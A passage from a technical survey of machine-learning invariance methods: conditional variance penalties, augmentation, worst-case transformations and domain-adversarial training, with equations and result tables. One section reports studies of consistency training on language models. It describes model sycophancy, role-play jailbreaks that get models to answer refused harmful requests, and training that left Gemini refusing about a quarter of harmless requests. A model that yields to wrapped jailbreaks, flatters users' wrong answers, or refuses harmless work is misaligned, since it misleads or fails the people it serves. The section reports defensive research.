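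The networks that transferred well in these tests come from the same collection as those that relied more on backgrounds in Moayeri and colleagues' tests. The results differ because the test data differ. In ordinary transfer learning, the new classifier is trained on labelled examples from the new task and tested on pictures from the same source. If aircraft usually appear against the sky in both, a feature that detects sky is useful. Waterbirds is also a transfer task, but half of its test pictures break the link between bird and background that the new classifier saw in training, so the same kind of feature causes errors.

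## Requiring the same prediction for two versions of one object

Adversarial training treats all changes below a certain size alike, but training data often contain better information about which changes a network should ignore. For example, if the same person wears glasses in two photographs, one taken indoors and one in sunlight, a network that detects glasses should give the same answer for both. Several methods penalize a network when its answers to such a pair differ. These methods come closer to counterfactual invariance than adversarial training does.

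### Conditional variance regularization

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, developed conditional variance regularization (CoRe) for data in which some images share an identifier, such as the name of the person in the picture. They assume an anti-causal graph. The label Y and the identity ID determine the core features. They also influence the style features, but an outside disturbance Δ can shift these:

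X_core = k(Y, ID)

X_style = h(Y, ID, noise) + Δ

X = g(X_core, X_style)

The environment affects both Y and Δ, so style can predict the label in the training data. For example, if most pictures of children come from places where they play, vigorous movement predicts that a figure is a child. CoRe can be used without knowing which environment an image came from. The graph is appropriate if Y is the object in front of the camera. But if Y is a label somebody gave to a finished picture, the picture causes the label, as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen acknowledge.

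CoRe minimizes

E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] + λ · E[ Var(f(X) | Y, ID) ].

The penalty is the variance of the network's score f(X) among images with the same label and identity, averaged over all such groups. Suppose the network gives one cow a score of 3 on grass and 1 on sand, and another cow 2.5 on grass and 2.3 on sand. The variances are 1 and 0.01, so the penalty is 0.505 before weighting by λ. The difference between the two cows' average scores does not add to the penalty, because the two animals may really look different.

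Pairs contain information that the three independences lack. For example, two pictures of the same animal in the same pose, one on grass and one on sand, would expose the left-or-right classifier based on Fawkes and Evans' coin flips. Real pairs are only approximate counterfactuals, because the pose and the light may change along with the landscape.

If the penalty removes all influence of style, the output depends only on label and identity. In the graph, the environment affects identity only through the label, so this output satisfies φ ⊥ E | Y.

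### Guarantees for large and small style shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's first theorem concerns logistic regression, a one-layer network whose score is a weighted sum xᵀθ of the pixels. The theorem assumes that style changes the image linearly, X = k(X_core) + W X_style, where the full-rank matrix W turns q style features into pixel changes. It also assumes that style varies continuously within each group, and that the probability that the number of images exceeds the number of groups by at least q approaches one as the dataset grows.

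Let L∞(θ) be the worst-case loss when style can shift by any amount. Under these assumptions, L∞ is infinite for ordinary training with probability one. For CoRe with an infinitely large λ, it converges to the lowest value that any θ can achieve. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Shifting style by an amount t in direction v changes the score by t · θᵀWv. Unless Wᵀθ = 0, some direction changes the score, and a large enough t makes the logistic loss as large as one likes.
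2. In a finite dataset, style always correlates slightly with the label by chance, so ordinary training gives it some weight.
3. An infinite penalty forces equal scores within every group. Images in a group have the same core features, so they differ only by W times a difference in style. Enough of these differences cover every style direction, which forces Wᵀθ = 0.
4. Among the weights that satisfy this condition, CoRe picks those with the lowest training loss, which approach the best possible ones as the data grow.

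If brightness could change without limit, a weight of just one millionth on it would be enough to make the loss infinite. Brightness in a real photograph is limited, so the infinite loss is less worrying than it seems.

The second theorem covers small shifts and applies to more general networks. Let ξ be the average squared shift in style, measured relative to how much style already varies within a group. Then

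worst-case loss ≈ E[ℓ] + √ξ · E[ sd(ℓ | Y, ID) ],

where sd is the standard deviation of the loss within a group. If the average loss is 0.30, the standard deviation is 0.20 and ξ is 0.04, the worst-case loss is about 0.34. The within-group spread predicts the damage from a shift because both depend on how steeply the loss changes with style. CoRe can therefore target shifts of size ξ by penalizing this standard deviation with λ = √ξ.

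The approximation holds only if the loss changes smoothly with style, the shifts are small, and style varies little within each group. It also describes the whole population, so a finite sample adds error. In most of their experiments, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen penalize the variance of the score instead, which the second theorem doesn't cover. On one dataset, though, the choice of penalty made no significant difference.

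Unlike Sinha and colleagues' guarantee, this one covers only shifts in style, and the size of a shift is measured relative to the variation within groups. A new landscape that changes most of the pixels can still count as a small shift if pictures of the same animal already vary that much. Neither theorem covers a change in class proportions.

### Experiments with confounded style

To test CoRe, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen made a style feature predict the label in training, then reversed the relation in testing. In their main example, a network had to detect eyeglasses in celebrity photographs. They compressed the training pictures with glasses more heavily, a difference people can barely see. Without CoRe, the network misclassified 2% of test images when the relation stayed the same, but 65% when the pictures without glasses were the more compressed ones. For CoRe, they grouped pictures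 of the same person wearing glasses, with 5,000 grouped observations among 20,000 images. With CoRe, the error was 13% before the reversal and 28% after.

| Task | Style feature | Ordinary training: same relation | Ordinary training: reversed | CoRe: same relation | CoRe: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or no glasses | image quality | 2% | 65% | 13% | 28% |
| Man or woman | glasses | 2.0% | 38.5% | 5.9% | 24.1% |
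| Adult or child (stick figures) | movement | 3% | 41% | 4% | 9% |
| Horse or elephant | colour | 24% | 52% | 30% | 30% |

CoRe reduced the error after every reversal, but it usually did worse than ordinary training when the relation stayed the same, because it did not use a feature that was useful there. A few groups are sometimes enough, such as 50 pairs among the 20,000 stick-figure images, but they have to contain the right kind of variation. In the man-or-woman task, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried penalizing the variance among all pictures with the same label, which did not reduce the error after the reversal.

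They also tried CoRe without a deliberate shift, training on about 290 photographs of ten people. On five such datasets, the error in detecting glasses on new people fell from 18–26% to 15–21%. With so few people, accidental differences between those with and without glasses can mislead a network, and CoRe seems to reduce its reliance on those differences.

In a second version of the eyeglasses experiment, each pair was a photograph and a copy of it at a different compression level. CoRe's error after the reversal fell from 28% to 13%, because only image quality now varied within a pair. Adding the same copies to ordinary training made no noticeable difference, because they were all low-quality images of people with glasses, so low quality still predicted glasses.

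### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Data augmentation adds rotated, recoloured or otherwise transformed copies of the training images, with their original labels. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, explain when this helps against distribution shift. In their causal graph, a hidden common cause affects both the environment and the label. For the cows and camels, this cause could be the country, since a photographer in Switzerland is more likely to find both a cow and a green pasture. The environment causes some image features, h_d, and the label causes others, h_y.

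Moving cows into the desert would break the link between landscape and species, but it is rarely practical. Augmentation can imitate this intervention if transforming the finished image gives the same result as changing h_d before taking the photograph:

aug(g(h_d, h_y)) = g(do(h_d), h_y),

where g is the process that turns features into an image. Ilse and colleagues call this condition intervention-augmentation equivariance. Rotating a picture of a digit satisfies it if h_d is the angle of the digit. If the random angles don't depend on the label, angle no longer predicts the label in the augmented data. The compressed copies in the eyeglasses experiment failed to do this, because their quality still depended on the label.

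Ilse and colleagues chose among ten augmentations by training a classifier to identify the environment from augmented images and keeping the augmentations that made this hardest. They then trained ordinary networks on the augmented data. When they trained on MNIST digits at three angles and tested on a fourth, this method led them to choose rotation, and average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 95.9%. In a version of MNIST where a digit's colour predicts its label in training but usually indicates the wrong label in testing, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 74.1%, which is nearly the maximum because a quarter of the labels are random errors. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of objects, random colour changes raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%. Most of that gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%.

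The selection rule has the same weakness as requiring φ ⊥ E. If class proportions differ between environments, an augmentation that destroys core features can score well.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, extend the idea to causal prediction with a hidden confounder that influences both input X and outcome Y. They prove that, for a linear Gaussian model with unlimited data, augmentations that leave the true effect of X on Y unchanged never increase the error that confounding causes in the estimated effect. These augmentations reduce the error exactly when they change the features through which the confounding acts.

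A small example illustrates the theorem. Let Y = X₁ + C and X₂ = C + N, where X₁, the hidden confounder C and the noise N are independent and have variance 1. Changing X₂ would not affect Y, but ordinary regression gives X₂ a weight of 1/2 because it is correlated with C. Adding random noise of variance 2 to X₂ during training reduces the weight to 1/4. Adding the noise to an unrelated third feature instead leaves the weight at 1/2.

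In this example, augmentation amounts to a penalty on changed predictions with its strength fixed at one. For a linear model with weight w on X₂, adding noise of variance σ² to X₂ increases the expected squared error by w²σ², which is also the average squared change in the prediction. An explicit penalty can have any strength λ. Adding one with λ = 9 to the augmented regression reduces the weight on X₂ from 1/4 to 1/22, while X₁ keeps its correct weight of 1.

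Akbar and colleagues strengthen augmentation in another way, by treating its random parameters, such as the angle of rotation, somewhat like an instrumental variable. Unlike an ordinary instrument, these parameters needn't be informative about the outcome, so they can't identify the causal effect on their own. Akbar and colleagues therefore add the ordinary training loss, weighted by α. In the linear model, this is equivalent to training on the worst augmentation within a range that widens as α shrinks.

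They tested this on data from a device in which a light sensor measures small images on a laptop screen. Hidden lamps affect both the sensor and the camera that records the images. Adding noise to the images gave an estimate closer to the true effect than ordinary regression did, and the worst-case version was closer still. The noise probably changes the true sensor reading slightly, so the theorem's conditions may not hold exactly.

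### Worst-case rotations and translations

The transformations used for augmentation can also serve as attacks. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, replaced the small pixel changes of adversarial training with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. These can change many pixels by a large amount, but each corresponds to a small movement of the camera. Their objective is

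E[ max ℓ(f(x′), Y) + λ · max D(f(x′), f(X)) ],

where each maximum is over the transformed versions x′ of the image X, and D measures the difference between two predictions. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D, the second term is the TRADES penalty applied to rotations and shifts.

Yang and colleagues prove two results for images that fall into non-overlapping sets, each containing the versions of one scene. If the network can represent every function that is constant on each set, then every minimizer of the worst-case loss is constant on each set. If the label probabilities are also the same for all versions of a scene, giving them all the same prediction doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because the best prediction is the same for every version. The argument doesn't apply to sets of images within a fixed pixel distance of each other, because these sets overlap. In Zhang's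 alternating intervals, for example, a chain of small steps connects inputs with opposite labels.

The experiments used a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A test image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 775 tested combinations of rotation and shift. "Worst of ten" means training on the most damaging of ten sampled transformations of each training image. The penalty in the table uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

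| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random transformations | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random transformations with penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of ten with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

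On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 15 points. The resulting accuracy was slightly higher than that from searching for the worst of ten transformations without a penalty, which takes much more computation. Yang and colleagues chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test set, so the figures for the penalized methods are somewhat inflated. But they report gains over a wide range of λ, and the choice alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference.

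On SVHN, the penalized networks were also more accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images. This agrees with the theory, since house numbers naturally appear at slightly different angles and a small tilt doesn't change the digit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell by two or three points.

### Transformations that change the label or miss the shift

Penalizing changed predictions is harmful if the transformation changes the correct label. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a network that gives the same output at every angle can't reliably tell the two apart. Ilse and colleagues rotated their training digits by up to 359 degrees, which makes some 6s and 9s ambiguous. Their test digits were tilted by at most 90 degrees, and overall accuracy stayed high. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting rotations to 30 degrees. A stronger penalty would make these errors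 worse, much as a larger perturbation budget increased excessive invariance in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

An augmentation that preserves the label can also be harmful. An upside-down horse is still a horse, but random rotations alone caused a drastic drop in accuracy on PACS. Ilse and colleagues suggest that networks rely on animals and people usually being upright. When they applied all ten augmentations together instead of the selected ones, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 70.5% on the rotated digits, from 74.1% to 65.4% on the coloured digits and from 74.9% to 58.8% on PACS. These results don't contradict Akbar and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the estimated effect in a linear model with unlimited data. But the results do make their advice to use outcome-invariant augmentation generously look risky for deep networks.

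Other failures occur because the transformation doesn't cover the shift in the test data. Yang and colleagues tested a network whose architecture handles rotations of exactly 90 degrees. Without training on random rotations, its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.9%, because the test used smaller angles. CoRe has the same limitation. If every photograph of a particular cow shows it on grass, the background doesn't vary within the group, so the penalty doesn't discourage the network from using the background.

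Adding noise can help even when it covers only some of the spurious features. Ilse and colleagues simulated data with five spurious and five core features and added noise to some of them. Regression with added noise reliably beat ordinary training only when the noise covered at least three spurious features, but it then did so even if some core features were noised too. With noise on all five spurious features and no core ones, it did as well as a regression that used only core features.

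### Consistency training of language models

Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, which often change a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. This is a form of sycophancy. Similarly, a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with text, such as a role-play, that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat both as failures of invariance. They pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which contains the same request plus the user's suggestion or the jailbreak text, and compare two methods:

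- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, records the model's own answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's internal activations on the two prompts. It penalizes the squared distance between them over the words that both prompts share at the end.

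Neither method uses the correct answer as its target. For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer and tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For jailbreaks, they trained separate models on harmful requests that the original model refused when asked directly but answered when jailbroken. The results for two Google models were as follows:

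| Model | Training | Avoids the suggested wrong answer | Accuracy on MMLU | Successful jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | none | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
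| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped most jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. A model that ignored the surrounding text would have answered these. Every jailbreak in the training data led to a refusal, so the model may have learned to depend on the surrounding text in a new way, by refusing whenever that text looks like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help.

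BCT also fixes the answers in advance, so the model trains on text that it might no longer produce itself. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model answer the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the clean prompt, then assigns probabilities to each word of the answer, and training moves the model towards those probabilities. Across three model families, this reduced the rate at which models adopted the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed answers. It also largely avoided the losses in ability that fixed answers caused, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

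These tests used only wrong suggestions, but users' suggestions are sometimes correct. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The methods were BCT, ACT, a method that matches attention patterns, and the reinforcement-learning method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which trains a model to choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. All four reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but on questions that the models could not answer unaided, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

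A model can minimize each of these objectives by ignoring the suggestion. Whether this is desirable depends on how the reliability of suggestions varies. A fixed degree of trust won't transfer between users who are usually right and users who are usually wrong. But if suggestions are reliably better than the model's own guesses, ignoring them wastes information.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the suggestion, which in training always came before the question. They compared suggestions that the original Llama followed about equally often in either position. ACT removed 82% of the influence of wrong suggestions placed before the answer options, but only 17% when they came after the options. In Llama, the effect of the rate-matching method depended much less on position. For most of these methods, then, even moving the same sentence within the prompt is a shift that the training pairs don't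 prepare the model for.

The methods also seem to leave the underlying mechanism in place. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, carry suggestions from the prompt to the answer. After training, Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values on the prompt without the suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

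Consistency training also depends on good behaviour on the clean prompt, because that behaviour is the training target. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their jailbreak data to prevent this. Africa and Mani tested several versions of the method on models that were already sycophantic. According to Gupta and colleagues, the training made those models more sycophantic, significantly so with ACT.

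## Domain-adversarial training: hiding the environment from the representation

Domain-adversarial training requires only a label for the environment each input came from, not the pairs of inputs showing the same thing that consistency penalties require. It is called adversarial because a second network is trained to predict the environment from the representation φ(X), while the layers that compute φ are trained to make that prediction fail. Unlike adversarial training, the method doesn't perturb images, and it directly targets one of the three independences, φ ⊥ E.

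### Gradient reversal

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed the method for domain adaptation. In this setting, a network has labelled data from a source environment but only unlabelled data from the target environment, where people will use it. Their network consists of a feature extractor that computes φ(X), a label classifier that predicts Y from φ(X), and an environment classifier that predicts E from φ(X). Training repeats these steps:

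1. Take a batch of labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and compute φ for all of them.
2. Predict the labels of the source images, which gives the loss L_label, and the environment of every image, which gives the loss L_env.
3. Update each classifier to lower its own loss.
4. Update the feature extractor to lower L_label − λL_env, so that the label becomes easier to predict and the environment harder.

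Standard training software lowers a single loss for all weights, but step 4 has to raise L_env while step 3 lowers it. Ganin and colleagues therefore insert a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the environment classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so one ordinary update carries out both steps. In an earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer also multiplies the gradient by λ.

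The weight λ usually starts at zero and grows during training. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026), which applies the method to brain scans, still uses Ganin's schedule, λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. With this schedule, λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

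Ganin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. The source data formed two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and the target data were the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target data, while the domain-adversarial network classified every point in both environments correctly. The two classes were equally common in both environments, which favours this method.

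### Why the optimum hides the environment

Suppose that half the images come from each environment, and let p₁(z) and p₂(z) be the probability densities of the features. For an image with features z, the best possible environment classifier gives the first environment a probability of p₁(z)/(p₁(z) + p₂(z)). Its average loss is then

ln 2 − D_JS(p₁, p₂),

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The feature extractor tries to raise this loss, so it lowers D_JS. The loss is highest when p₁ = p₂, which is φ ⊥ E. At that point the environment classifier can only answer "fifty-fifty", with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, prove a more general version of this result.

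The argument assumes that the environment classifier is always optimal. In practice, the classifier has limited capacity and its training lags behind the changing features.

Other methods drop the second network and penalize a distance between the feature distributions. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) gives the formulas for two common ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of the features, which a kernel function defines implicitly. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian one, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it imposes the same condition as the environment classifier. CORAL compares the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of d features:

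L_CORAL = ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is a weaker requirement. If grass appears in 30% of the pictures in one environment and 70% in the other, a feature that is 1 for grass and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in both. The CORAL loss is zero, although the grass reveals the environment 70% of the time.

*Moment Alignment* (2025) points out that most of these methods were designed for adaptation to a known target. Without target data, researchers align several training environments with one another. For example, *Biologically Informed Representation Learning for Robust Cross-Center Generalization of MALDI-TOF Mass Spectrometry* (2026) averages the CORAL loss over all pairs of training environments. Aligning the training environments gives no guarantee for a new environment that differs from all of them.

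### The error bound behind the method

Ganin and colleagues based their method on a line of theory that includes a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a yes-or-no classifier h in the source and target environments. Leaving out a term for finite samples, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + β.

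The divergence d is twice the largest difference between the environments in how often two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. β is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the single classifier that does best on both environments together. The proof is short:

1. Wherever h is wrong in the target environment, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target environment.
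2. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½d higher than in the source environment.
3. In the source environment, h and h* disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Labelled source data are enough to reduce ε_S(h). Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d, which is small if no classifier can tell the environments apart. Estimating β requires target labels, so domain-adversarial training leaves it uncontrolled. Ben-David and colleagues expect β to be small when adaptation makes sense, but β depends on the representation, which changes during training.

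*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an invariant representation raises β from 0 to 1. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere, so β is 0 on the original inputs. The representation φ adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both environments then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so φ ⊥ E holds exactly. But the label is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target, so every classifier on φ is wrong in exactly one environment at each point. This makes β equal to 1, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target example wrong.

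The classes in this example are equally common in both environments, so a change in label proportions didn't cause the failure. The objective favors features with the same overall distribution in both environments, but it doesn't require target cows to lie in the same region of feature space as source cows.

### When label proportions differ

If label proportions do change, φ ⊥ E forces errors however the features line up. Suppose cows make up 50% of the animals in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that sees only φ must answer "cow" equally often in both, say for a share q of the pictures. Its error rate in each environment is at least the difference between q and the true share of cows, so the two error rates sum to at least

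|q − 0.5| + |0.9 − q| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier that is perfect in the first environment gets at least 40% of the pictures wrong in the second. The condition φ ⊥ E also rules out a classifier that gets 5% of the pictures wrong in each environment, because its error rates sum to only 0.1. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, with groups of people in place of environments, and show that it is tight, meaning that some classifiers reach it.

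Imperfect alignment lowers the bound. If the classifier answers "cow" 10 percentage points more often in the second environment, the sum must be at least 0.3. Zhao and colleagues prove a different bound that depends on how well the features are aligned:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( √D_JS(labels) − √D_JS(features) )²,

as long as the labels differ between environments at least as much as the features do. With perfect alignment and the same shares of cows, it gives only about 0.07, so the simple counting argument is much stronger in this case.

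When the target data are unlabelled, the training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because the feature extractor can keep the source classes apart and still achieve φ ⊥ E by mapping the surplus target cows to camel features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed this kind of collapse. In four digit-recognition tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that target accuracy rose in the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theory, since the label proportions differed between these datasets, but the datasets also differed in other ways.

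Domain-adversarial training also penalizes the wrong features. In the earlier example, a cow-like shape appears in 50% of the pictures in the first environment and 74% in the second. An environment classifier that predicts "second" whenever a cow-like shape is present is right 62% of the time, so the feature extractor learns to suppress shape, a core feature. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, repeats a similar warning from earlier work that adversarial removal can backfire when the label naturally correlates with the source.

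### Conditional alignment

A natural remedy is to require φ ⊥ E | Y instead, so that cow-like features can become more common when cows do. In CDANN (Li et al., 2018), the environment classifier has to tell apart examples with the same label from different environments. This requires labels in every environment, which researchers have when they train on several labelled environments but not when the target is unlabelled.

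Long and colleagues' CDAN, also from 2018, uses the network's own predictions in place of the missing labels. Its environment classifier receives the features multiplied by the predicted probability of each class, so 100 features and two classes give 200 numbers. Adding the two blocks of 100 gives back φ, because the probabilities sum to 1. If all 200 numbers are independent of the environment, then φ is too, so CDAN still satisfies φ ⊥ E at its optimum, despite the word "conditional" in its name. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that Zhao's lower bound also applies to CDAN.

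They call φ ⊥ E | Y "generalized label shift", and show that under this condition

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 × (the highest error rate for any one class in the source environment).

This is because each class now has the same error rate in both environments, so changing the class proportions only changes the weight of each rate in the overall error. If no class has an error rate above 5%, the errors in the two environments sum to at most 0.1, even if the proportion of cows rises from 50% in one to 90% in the other.

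To impose the condition without target labels, the method weights each source example by w, the ratio of its class's share of the target environment to that class's share of the source. Source cows get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and source camels 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The environment classifier then compares the target features with the weighted source features.

The weights themselves have to be estimated from the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier uses shape, which is right 80% of the time for either species. In the source environment, 40% of the pictures are cows that it calls cows and 10% are camels that it calls cows. In the target environment it answers "cow" for 74% of the pictures. The weights must therefore satisfy

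0.4 w_cow + 0.1 w_camel = 0.74
0.1 w_cow + 0.4 w_camel = 0.26,

and the solution is 1.8 and 0.2, as it should be.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this on digits, on VisDA, where the network moves from synthetic to real images, and on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in several visual styles. To create a larger difference in label proportions, they also discarded 70% of the source images from half of the classes. Target accuracy was as follows:

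| Training | Digits | VisDA | VisDA, unbalanced | Office-Home, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 77.2% | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Domain-adversarial | 93.2% | 61.9% | 52.9% | 51.8% |
| Domain-adversarial, estimated weights | 94.9% | 63.5% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| Domain-adversarial, true weights | 95.3% | 64.2% | 62.1% | 60.9% |

With roughly balanced classes, ordinary domain-adversarial training helped a lot and the weights added little. On the unbalanced data, it lost most of this benefit, and the weights restored much of it. In an experiment on unbalanced digits, applying the true weights to the label loss raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 84.5%, whereas applying them to the environment classifier's loss raised it to 94.4%. This is good evidence that the unweighted alignment caused the damage.

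All these figures are the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. They probably overstate the performance of ordinary domain-adversarial training in particular, because its accuracy declined as training went on.

Even with the right weights, matching the overall distributions doesn't guarantee φ ⊥ E | Y. In Zhao's example of the two intervals, the classes are balanced, so both weights are 1 and the weighted method reduces to the unweighted one. The feature distributions match perfectly, but the classes are swapped. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching is enough if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both environments. Checking this condition requires target labels. Their formula for the weights also assumes that the features already satisfy φ ⊥ E | Y, which is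 what training is supposed to achieve, and in their experiments the estimated weights did not fully converge to the true ones.

### Can a fresh classifier still recover the environment?

The environment classifier's loss during training is weak evidence that the features are independent of the environment. *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression* (2026) trains a network to give the same features for simulated and real measurements from a cosmic-ray detector. Its environment classifier's loss stayed at about 0.69 throughout training, which matches the theoretical optimum, but a classifier that never learned anything would have the same loss.

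A better test is to freeze the features and train a new classifier on them to predict the environment. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), for example, trains three such classifiers to predict which of two collections a picture of a skin lesion came from, and tests them on pictures they weren't trained on.

Failure to recover the environment is informative only if the new classifier is strong enough. *FairNVT* (2026), which uses noise to hide sensitive attributes in image features, found that networks with more layers recovered more of the remaining information. *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (2026), a study of particle-collision data, includes two controls. When the researchers shuffled the environment labels, the test classifier's accuracy was 20%, which is chance for five environments. When they added the true environment to the features, accuracy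 was 100%, so the classifier could detect the information when present.

Some methods make the representation nearly independent of the hidden attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses a different technique to remove gender from representations of short biographies, then tests whether three types of newly trained classifiers can recover it. Their accuracy was only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession stayed between 73% and 75%. On another text dataset, one of the classifiers still recovered the hidden attribute with accuracy about 7 points above chance.

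Without measures to hide it, the environment can dominate a representation. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large networks for microscope images of tissue. In nine of them, the similarity of two images' features depended more on a shared hospital than on a shared cancer type, judging by each image's 200 nearest neighbours.

However, environment information in φ need not affect the predictions. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this by appending the environment label to a network's features and forcing the final classifier to ignore it. The features then reveal the environment, but every prediction stays the same. Robustness depends on what information the final classifier uses, and testing φ for environment information doesn't measure that.

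Removing information about the environment doesn't reliably help either. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals in the mean and scale of features, to tissue-image networks. A combined score for accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 configurations and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points, possibly because the correction also removed information about the disease. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the risk of losing useful information grows with the number of environments, because a feature that is reliable in most of them doesn't count as invariant if it varies in one.

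## Invariant risk minimization: one classifier that is optimal in every environment

Domain-adversarial training and its conditional variants constrain how often each feature occurs, whereas the third independence, Y ⊥ E | φ(X), constrains what a feature indicates about the label. Statisticians first used this condition to find causes among measured variables. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) extends it to features that a network learns.

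### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with a list of measured variables and look for the direct causes of Y among them. They assume that the environments differ through interventions on other variables, never on Y itself, and mostly that no hidden variable confounds the relationship. The mechanism that produces Y from its direct causes is then the same everywhere, so Y ⊥ E | X_S holds when S is the set of direct causes. Their procedure has three steps:

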